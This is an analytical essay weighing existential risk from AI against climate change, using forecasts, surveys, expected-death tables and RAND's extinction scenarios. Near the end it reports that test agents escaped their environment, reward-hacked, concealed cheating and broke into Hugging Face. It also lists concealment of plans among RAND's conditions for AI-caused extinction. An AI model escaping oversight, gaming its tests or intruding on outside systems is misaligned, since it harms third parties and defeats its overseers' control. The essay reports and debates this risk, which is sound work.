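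Ord's odds cover human extinction, a permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. They exclude disasters that humanity would survive. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) pointed out that climate change or nuclear war is probably far more likely to kill billions of people than to end humanity.

Ord wrote that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If the risk from AI is a third of his estimate and the risk from climate change is three times his estimate, AI is still about eleven times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, was surprised that Ord claimed even that much precision. Aird also couldn't tell whether the AI estimate included people deliberately using a powerful system to do harm. If it didn't, the total risk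 from AI should be higher than 1 in 10.

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new risk estimates and said that none had changed very much. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. On AI, he found it reassuring that governments had begun to take the danger seriously and that the leading systems were now language models, which were trained on a vast amount of text about human values and were not agents unless people turned them into agents. He was worried that the world's largest companies had started to race one another. Companies have since built a great many agents, so the point that language models are not agents by default looks less reassuring in 2026.

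In September 2026, Ord told Chico Harlan of *The New York Times* that he thinks AI poses a larger risk of ending humanity than climate change does. Malaysia's *The Star* also ran Harlan's report, as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). Ord's claim is much narrower than that headline, since it leaves open which problem will cause more suffering or deserves more of a government's time.

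Other forecasters give lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Ord's 10 per cent is about 26 times the superforecasters' figure, though the tournament used a stricter test than his, defining extinction as a world population below 5,000. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups have since done about equally well on 38 short-term questions, so their record doesn't show which group to believe about 2100.

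The superforecasters still thought AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But the published extinction figures don't list climate change separately, so they can't show that forecasters rank AI above it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1 per cent. Their figures for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to less than half of that. The gap may mean nothing, because they estimated the total separately, but it is large enough that it could include a risk of extinction from climate change.

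The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures for a less extreme outcome, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The figures come from a panel of AI experts surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert put the chance of this outcome by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. The experts attributed about 30 per cent of all risk of a catastrophe on that scale to AI if progress is slow, and about two-thirds if it is rapid. Their view of how far AI outranks other dangers therefore depends a good deal on the pace of AI progress.

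### Could climate change end humanity?

Ord divides climate risk into three questions: how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause and how much damage the warming will do. He has good news about the first two. Many of the most alarming studies assumed a path called RCP 8.5, the worst of the four that climate scientists originally used, and Ord says it is now clear that the world is not on it. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. For forty years the likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance that the true figure was higher. It is now 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95 per cent chance that the figure is below 5°C. The middle of the range has barely moved, but Ord thinks much of the danger to humanity's existence came from the high end.

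Current projections fit this account. Harlan says earlier ones suggested that the world might warm by 4°C. In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projected that warming could reach 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 on current policies, or 2.6°C if governments carry out their latest pledges, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If governments also meet their net-zero targets, warming would be about 2.1°C.

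But the improvement seems to have stopped. UNEP's projected warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). A year later it was still 2.8°C, and the projection based on pledges had risen from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. One of UNEP's authors attributed the worse outlook to the United States leaving the Paris climate agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to The Straits Times' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action, UN chief warns*. Warming would also continue after 2100 on current policies, so counting harm only up to that year leaves some of it out.

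Ord had no comparable good news about how much damage a given amount of warming would do, and people who think climate change could be an existential risk have their best argument here. In "Climate Endgame" (2022), Luke Kemp of Cambridge University and ten colleagues argued that scientists had badly neglected the worst cases and had studied warming of 3°C or more far less than its likelihood warranted. They worried that famine, disease and extreme weather could set off wars and the collapse of states, not that heat alone would kill everyone. They estimated that if emissions and population both grew strongly, about 2 billion people could be living in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with some 30 million today.

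Kemp and his colleagues did not estimate the probability of extinction, but called for research that would make a sensible estimate possible. Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that researchers had, if anything, paid too much attention to extreme scenarios, because so many studies used RCP 8.5. Both could be right, because scientists have run that scenario many times to estimate ordinary losses, such as lower crop yields, but have rarely used it to study whether a society would collapse.

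Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and a longtime funder of climate projects, argued in a 2025 essay that climate change will not wipe out humanity and that people will be able to live and thrive in most of the world. But Katherine Richardson, a University of Copenhagen professor who studies the limits of the Earth's natural systems, told Harlan that most human progress took place within a narrow range of temperatures, and that nobody knows for certain whether people could thrive in a world two or three degrees warmer. She also said that people might lose control of the process, a fear AI researchers also have about AI.

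Richardson's uncertainty is a good reason to distrust a figure as exact as 1 in 1,000, but it doesn't show that the true figure is near 1 in 10. Evidence that people might stop thriving doesn't show this either, since a much poorer and more violent world of several billion people could still recover. Climate change would also have to prevent recovery, perhaps in combination with a nuclear war or a pandemic. Ord's table handles such combinations poorly because it gives each danger its own row. If warming helped to start a nuclear war that ended civilisation, it isn't obvious which row the result belongs in.

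Some of the dispute is about the word "existential". Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote in September 2026 that the existential threat from climate change, unlike that from AI, is not hypothetical, because it is already killing people. Ord would agree about the deaths but not call them existential, because humanity will survive them. His figures use this definition, though it must seem very strange to a family that has lost its home or to people whose country may disappear under the sea.

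### Deaths now and deaths to come

Stokes pointed to the deadly heatwaves in Europe that summer and an avalanche in Nepal in August. The annual toll is much larger than these examples suggest. In 2025 the Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, estimated that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. Many of those deaths would have occurred without global warming. In a 2021 study, Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues attributed 37 per cent of heat deaths in 43 countries to human-caused climate change. If that share held worldwide, climate change would account for about 200,000 heat deaths a year, before subtracting any deaths from cold that warming prevented.

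If the measure is harm already under way, climate change is clearly worse than runaway AI, which is not known to have killed anyone. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

People are poor judges of this measure, however, because they get used to harm that continues year after year, as Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Harlan about climate change. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, much as they worry more about flying than driving. Both remarks are reasons to compare the risks by counting deaths rather than news coverage, though neither shows that fears about AI are exaggerated.

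The usual way to compare a certain harm with an uncertain one is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 0.1 per cent chance amounts to 8 million. Ord's figures are 10 per cent for AI and 0.1 per cent for climate change. If these were chances of extinction, AI would be a hundred times worse by this measure.

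Comparing only the chances of extinction leaves out almost all of climate change's likely victims, who would die without humanity ending. The best-known estimate of these deaths comes from R. Daniel Bressler's 2021 paper "The Mortality Cost of Carbon", which projects 83 million excess deaths by 2100 if emissions stay high and the world warms by about 4.1°C. In expected deaths, that equals a 1.04 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people. By this measure, AI is the more pressing threat only if its chance of causing extinction is above roughly 1 per cent.

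Bressler's figure of 83 million deaths needs updating because it is for 4.1°C of warming, which the world is not on course for. He projected 9 million deaths if much deeper emissions cuts kept warming to about 2.4°C. A straight line between his two results gives 18 million deaths at 2.6°C and 26 million at 2.8°C. This estimate is crude, since deaths also depend on how quickly the warming comes and how rich people are by then, but it lowers the point at which the ranking reverses to between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent.

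| Estimate | Chance or warming | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| AI: Ord's figure, treated as extinction | 10% | 800 million |
| AI: experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% | 240 million |
| AI: superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | 30 million |
| Climate: Bressler, high emissions | 4.1°C | 83 million |
| Climate: straight line between Bressler's results | 2.6 to 2.8°C | 18 to 26 million |
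| Climate: Bressler, deep cuts | 2.4°C | 9 million |

By Ord's estimate or that of the tournament's AI experts, AI is the greater threat on every climate path. By the superforecasters' estimate, climate change is far worse than AI at 4.1°C of warming and slightly less bad at 2.8°C. Progress on climate change since 2021 has therefore done as much to put AI ahead in this comparison as any news about AI could have.

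Both sides of the table leave out a lot. Bressler counted deaths from temperature but not those from storms, floods, crop failures, infectious diseases and wars, which are the ones that worried Kemp. A 2 per cent chance of warming leading to a billion deaths through famine and war would alone add 20 million expected deaths. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, so most calculations treat it as zero, which is surely wrong.

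The AI figures omit disasters short of extinction. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.13 per cent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Even if each disaster short of extinction killed only a tenth, including them would raise the expected deaths implied by these forecasts from 30 million to about 44 million. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would also increase AI's toll relative to that of climate change, because heat kills mostly old people and extinction would kill people of all ages.

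A sceptic can reject all the AI figures. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such dangers and that he worries more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI. In a population of 8 billion, a probability of 1 in 10,000 would mean 800,000 expected deaths, fewer than climate change would cause on any of these paths. Any such estimate is as much a guess as the probability behind it. Unlike Etzioni, Bhattacharya and Bera took the risk seriously in their climate newsletter for Mint, where they called odds of 10 to 25 per cent unscientific but high enough to warrant concern.

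### Counting people who are not yet born

Longtermists think this calculation misses most of what is at stake because it leaves out future generations. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, with 100 million births a year, somewhat fewer than now. There would then be 100 trillion future people, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean 100 million expected deaths, more than Bressler's 83 million. Counted this way, the ranking flips far below 1 per cent or even 0.2 per cent, and almost any probability that a sceptic would grant puts AI ahead of the deaths that climate change is likely to cause.

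The same step also makes climate change look much worse. A 1 in 1,000 chance that it ends humanity would mean an expected loss of 100 billion lives, over a thousand times Bressler's figure. A longtermist therefore has a strong reason to care about extreme warming, but the tens of millions of people who may die from less extreme warming this century hardly affect the total.

Many critics reject the method because of that result. The philosopher Émile Torres argues that it makes the suffering of poor people in a warming world look trivial beside trillions of imaginary people. Others think that failing to create people harms nobody, since no one exists to miss out. They can still care about the future, because someone born in 2060 who dies in a heatwave in 2090 is a real victim. The method is also suspect because it lets a one-in-a-million guess outweigh 83 million deaths, when nobody can tell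 one in a million from one in a billion for an event that has never happened.

David Thorstad has made another objection, which is that longtermists' own pessimism implies a much smaller future population. If humanity faces a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe per century, and the danger stays that high, humanity will last only about six centuries on average. At 100 million births a year, that is 60 billion future people rather than 100 trillion. Adding the 8 billion alive today, a 0.12 per cent chance of extinction would mean an expected loss of life equal to Bressler's 83 million deaths. The chance of extinction above which AI outranks climate change is then more than a thousand times higher than it was with 100 trillion future people, and it falls within the range that people argue about.

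Ord's answer would presumably be what he calls existential security, a future in which people have reduced the risk and keep it low. If people who survive this dangerous period can reasonably expect a very long future, the calculation can again include trillions of future people. But then the case for ranking AI so high depends on the risk staying low in every later century, as well as on it being high in this one.

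Objections to longtermism don't answer someone who thinks the danger is large and close. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance within a decade implies 800 million expected deaths among people alive now, without counting future generations. Longtermism is needed mainly by people who put the probability well below 1 per cent and still want to rank AI first, though critics sometimes treat it as the foundation of the whole case for worrying about AI.

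### How much time is left

Climate change has no single deadline, but the effect of delay is fairly well known. UNEP estimates that every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. To stay on the least bad path UNEP considered, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 18 per cent from their 2025 level by 2030 and by 45 per cent by 2035. If governments kept all their pledges, emissions would fall by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. Getting back to 1.5°C would then mean removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and it is uncertain whether anyone can do that. Some damage, such as the loss of ice sheets, may be irreversible.

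There may be a deadline for learning to control AI, because anything people learn after a system escapes control for good comes too late. Nobody knows when that deadline is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI will arrive this century, with 2047 as the median year. They expect AI to reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours in 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolated that AI will be able to automate research projects lasting months in 2028.

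If the danger from AI begins around 2047, the next ten years matter more for climate change, because emissions have to be cut in those years. If it begins in 2028, AI looks more urgent, but there may not be time for much of what governments could do. Governments agreed a climate convention in 1992 and took until 2015 to reach the Paris Agreement. At the same pace, an AI treaty begun now would take until 2049. People who worry about AI can use this to argue for starting early even if AGI is a long way off.

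### Where extra effort would do the most good

Jaan Tallinn's test of how important, tractable and neglected a problem is amounts to asking how much good one more dollar or one more researcher would do. Effective altruists estimate it roughly like this:

good done by an extra dollar ∝ scale × tractability ÷ current spending

Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Dividing by current spending accounts for neglectedness, since the first million dollars usually does more good than the thousandth million. Ord's estimates cover only scale, as Aird noted, so they aren't enough to decide where to give money.

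The world spends far more on climate change than on AI safety. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance worldwide in 2023 and expected the 2024 total to exceed $2 trillion. There is no equally thorough count for AI safety, but people in the field estimate that grants totalled very roughly $100 million a year in 2023 and 2024, excluding what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The total has probably grown a good deal since. But even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, at $10 billion, the world would still be spending about 190 times as much on climate change.

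That comparison overstates the case for AI, because most climate finance is ordinary investment in things like wind farms, which investors expect to pay for themselves. It is fairer to compare donations. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that donors gave between $9 billion and $16 billion to limit climate change in 2023, around a hundred times the estimate for AI safety grants.

A person can consistently believe that climate change is a greater threat than AI and that the next donation should go to AI safety. Suppose they expect climate change to do ten times as much harm, but climate work gets a hundred times as much money. If doubling the money would solve the same share of either problem, an extra dollar does ten times as much good when spent on AI safety. That advantage shrinks as AI safety gets more money, and it would disappear if AI safety spending rose tenfold while climate spending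 stayed the same.

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament reasoned in much this way. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. They still gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. But in the survey after the tournament, they put nuclear risk first when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. They apparently favoured AI for the extra resources more because it was short of money than because they thought it the bigger danger.

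Tractability is the weakest part of the case for prioritising AI. In the example above, if doubling the effort would solve 10 per cent of the climate problem but only 1 per cent of the AI problem, AI's whole advantage disappears. Geoffrey Hinton's worry that nobody knows what to do about AI is alarming, but by this measure it counts against spending the next dollar on AI, as does Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. The usual reply is that a young field has more easy discoveries left, which turns David Thorstad's fishing pond analogy into a reason for optimism. That is a reasonable hope, but there isn't much evidence of how much progress more money would bring.

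Neglectedness also doesn't favour all AI safety work over all climate work. Adding a dollar to the trillions already spent on solar power, electric cars and the like may achieve little, but very few people study the worst climate scenarios that Kemp and his colleagues described. A donor who gave weight to neglectedness, and who doubted that anyone yet knows how to align a superintelligence, could reasonably fund research on those scenarios instead of AI safety.

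## How much weight can estimates of AI catastrophe bear?

All the AI figures in these calculations come from asking people what they think, because there have been no AI catastrophes to count. The climate figures also contain guesses, but they rest on far more measurement, so anyone who ranks the two threats is comparing numbers of very different quality.

### Where the numbers come from

Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and thermometers on land and at sea now record the warming. Scientists can also test climate models by comparing old projections with what happened next. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues did this for 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007. Ten agreed with the observed warming, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers corrected for modellers' mistaken assumptions about future emissions and other influences on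 the climate.

Estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, have no track record behind them. No superintelligence has ever existed, so forecasters have no cases of humans keeping or losing control of one to learn from.

Climate research relies more on judgement the further it moves from predicting temperature. Nobody knows exactly how much warming would make a major ice sheet or ocean current collapse. In 2009 Elmar Kriegler and colleagues asked experts, as AI forecasters do, and calculated from their answers that 2 to 4°C of warming above the 2000 level had at least a 16 per cent chance of triggering at least one of five such tipping points. Those experts could draw on ice cores and ocean models. Social collapse is even harder to predict, because no physical law describes how a government will respond to famine.

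Toby Ord's figures for the chance that climate change or AI will end humanity are both judgements, so comparing them means comparing two guesses. If we compare deaths this century instead, the AI figure is still a guess, but the climate estimate rests at least partly on measurement.

### What AI researchers think

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four since 2016. It collected responses to the latest in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied. After the group removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

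The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

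News reports often call this figure the chance of extinction, but it also includes permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it doesn't know how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, but that some evidence suggests the share is low. Multiplying 10 per cent by the world's population therefore doesn't give the expected number of deaths.

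Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply, but AI Impacts has a good answer. Its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", it pays people to take part, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question that year finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else. So alarmed specialists did not produce the headline figure. But it is hard to be confident in the figure's quality when people who have barely thought about the subject give much the same answer as people who have studied it.

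The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which AI Impacts randomly assigned 2,778 researchers to different versions of the question. The median estimate was 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, 5 per cent for that outcome within a hundred years, and 10 per cent for that outcome from people's inability to control AI. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. According to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*, between 41 and 51 per cent of researchers put the chance above 10 per cent, depending on the version.

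Estimated dates varied even more with the question. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

The most extreme case comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which used a different group of respondents. Some were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Estimates of the probability of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. A fall of that size would reduce 5 per cent to about 1 in 20 million, and the expected deaths among 8 billion people from 400 million to 400. AI Impacts replies that nobody else seems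 to have found this effect, and that a researcher who meant a tiny number would have typed 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. That is fair, but whether AI or climate change is judged the worse threat should not depend on which examples respondents have just read.

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern, though the response rate was just 4 per cent. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. As many respondents wanted faster development as wanted slower. A researcher can consistently give disaster a 10 per cent chance and worry more about something likelier, but these answers don't show that AI researchers as a group are urgently calling for a slowdown.

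People inside the companies often give higher figures, but they are not all answering the same question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several estimates, including one from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so the two figures cannot be meaningfully averaged.

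Estimates of 10 per cent are now so common that they may be prompting more of the same. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. He does not treat their answers as independent judgements, because they probably echo published polls. People can also echo earlier estimates. When Geoffrey Hinton accepted a figure of 10 per cent on *Newsnight*, he was responding to Evan Hubinger's estimate.

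### Can anyone justify a number?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should ignore all of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can defend a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deducing it from a reliable theory or by having a good track record. For example, insurers can count car accidents. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a species, but they can count thousands of small impacts and calculate how often a large one should occur. Nobody has a comparable count or theory for losing control of AI.

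Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a forecaster's record may not reveal their skill at very rare events, because someone can be excellent at forecasting elections and hopeless at rare events without anyone noticing. For example, one forecaster might give the true probability of every event, while another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. If they forecast different events, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one was 95 per cent likely to come out ahead under a common scoring rule. If they answered the same questions, tens of thousands would probably be enough, but nobody has a record that long either.

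They also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules also encourage higher estimates, because a forecaster who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty if it happens, while one who gives 1 per cent to an event that never happens receives only a tiny penalty.

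This is the best argument against treating p(doom) as a measurement. The argument that the estimates are biased in one direction is weaker, because AI researchers also have a strong reason to believe that their life's work won't kill everyone, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

The lack of a reliable number does not make the risk small, as Aryeh Englander pointed out in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He argued that if nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, nobody can confidently say that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. He wanted policies that would do good across a range of possible risks.

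Hattiangadi and colleagues face the same difficulty when they call any rational estimate of p(doom) "minuscule". That is also an estimate, and they have no better data than Hubinger has. They could reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever predicts something extraordinary, which is why people can dismiss an alien invasion without calculating its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also use the example of aliens. But superintelligence differs from an alien invasion because several of the world's richest companies are trying to bring it about. They may fail, but a claim about how likely they are to fail also needs an argument.

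AI Impacts defends guesses about AI risk by arguing that governments can't avoid making them. A government that leaves AI alone is in effect guessing that the danger is small, even if it never writes down a number. On this view, the surveys at least disprove the once common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about the danger.

How precise an estimate has to be depends on the decision. A doctoral researcher commenting on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested first deciding how high the risk would have to be to change a policy. Someone who would support inspections of AI companies at any risk above 0.1 per cent does not need to know whether the true figure is 3 or 12 per cent. Ranking AI against climate change by expected deaths requires much more precise estimates. The ranking reverses at a risk somewhere between 0.2 and 1 per cent, and careful forecasters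 disagree about whether the true risk is above or below that range. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at almost zero.

Averaging the opinions doesn't help much. If one expert says 10 per cent and another says 1 in 100,000, the ordinary mean is about 5 per cent, but the geometric mean, which gives a tenfold difference the same weight at every scale, is 0.1 per cent. Someone who thinks the two experts equally likely to be right should still use 5 per cent, so one confident pessimist can dominate the result. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates showed how much choices about averaging can affect an estimate. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6 per cent, in an essay contest whose organisers had considered a range of 7 to 35 per cent.

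### How could AI kill everyone?

Another approach is to set the probability aside and work out what human extinction would physically require. In their 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

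They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out, and the smoke would block less sunlight than the debris from the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. They found disease more plausible. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might rebuild the species, but a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had cut themselves off.

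In their view, ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Vermeer notes that people produce a greater mass of plastic every year. That comparison makes producing the gases sound easier than it is, because plastic has an enormous industry behind it and nobody has to hide its production.

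The team also identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to get human help while concealing its plans, and the means to keep going after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

In November 2026 the Breakthrough Journal, the magazine of an American environmental think tank that favours technological solutions, published an essay that uses the RAND study to argue that extinction is the wrong standard. The essay's two writers, who have long criticised apocalyptic claims about the environment, correctly point out that RAND ruled out nuclear war as an extinction threat only because some people would survive, even though hundreds of millions or perhaps billions would die.

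They are less accurate about the rest of the study. They write that RAND tried to falsify extinction scenarios, but Vermeer's team tried to falsify the claim that no such scenarios exist. They contrast the findings on nuclear war and greenhouse gases but leave out disease, the scenario that most worries people who study AI and biology. They also wonder why an AI that could secretly take over enough factories to heat the planet couldn't build more warheads. The question is a good one because the study's nuclear result depends on the size of today's arsenals. A partial answer is that warheads need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors watch closely.

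Existential-risk researchers, by contrast, object that the study understates the risk. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It notes that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million. The group argues that an AI that took control in this way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone else. The comparison omits the soldiers who had already died fighting and the German army that was ready to occupy the country. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. But the group is right that RAND set a very high threshold, since people could lose control of their future long before they faced extinction.

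For most government decisions, the *Breakthrough Journal* writers have the stronger argument about standards. A government that prevents an engineered pandemic has done its job whether the virus would have killed a tenth of humanity or all of it. The writers' standard also allows a fairer comparison with climate change, though longtermists will still treat extinction as a separate category.

A catastrophe standard does not automatically produce better numbers, however. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 272 experts over several rounds on the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses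 or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so a government learns little from these estimates about the risk of either a loss on that scale or a million deaths.

The *Breakthrough Journal* writers go too far when they call misalignment an incoherent idea. They complain that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys instructions by hacking a website, and that humanity has no single will for a machine to follow. Obeying a harmful request and disobeying instructions are different problems, and using one name for both does cause confusion. But we can tell that a company has lost control of a system that hacks a website against instructions without first settling what humanity wants.

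### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to the summary of their findings in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test worked so that they could cheat on it.

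People who fear runaway AI saw this as an early case of it, because the agents coordinated and pursued something their makers had not asked for, without the knowledge of the researchers running the test. The incident helped bring such fears back into public debate. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

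Hattiangadi and colleagues blame OpenAI alone. The company had trained its models to persist, removed many safeguards, set them tasks that seemed impossible and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. The models then engaged in reward hacking, which means completing a task in a way its designers did not intend. Much simpler machines, including robot vacuum cleaners, do this too, and nobody considers it rebellion. The Breakthrough Journal writers add that training had rewarded cheating whenever it went undetected, which taught the models to cheat and to hide it. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits to find out where it breaks.

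The two sides agree on nearly all the facts. Bad incentives explain why the agents behaved as they did, but they don't show that OpenAI was in control. Most researchers who worry about alignment expect trouble to come from this kind of incentive, where training rewards something slightly different from what people want. It also doesn't matter much whether the agents had intentions, because Hugging Face suffered the same break-in either way. The comparison with a prototype aircraft crashing on its own airfield fails because this failure harmed an outside company.

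The incident is much weaker evidence that more capable models would destroy humanity. OpenAI had switched off protections it uses in its products, and people stopped the agents. The *Breakthrough Journal* writers say that no released model with reasonable safeguards has shown clear evidence of dangerous misalignment. If similar break-ins continue after companies have fixed their incentives and supervision, carelessness will be a much less convincing explanation. Carelessness already has to explain incidents at more than one company, since Anthropic disclosed its own that summer.

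The same event convinced so few people to change sides because they started from very different estimates. Suppose that a break-in like this is twice as likely in a world where people will eventually lose control of AI as in one where they won't. Someone who had put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent should then raise it to about 2 per cent, and someone who had put it at 10 per cent should raise it to about 18 per cent. Both are now more worried, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about nine. The assumption that the break-in is twice as likely is also a guess, like the starting estimates.

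### Acting without a reliable number

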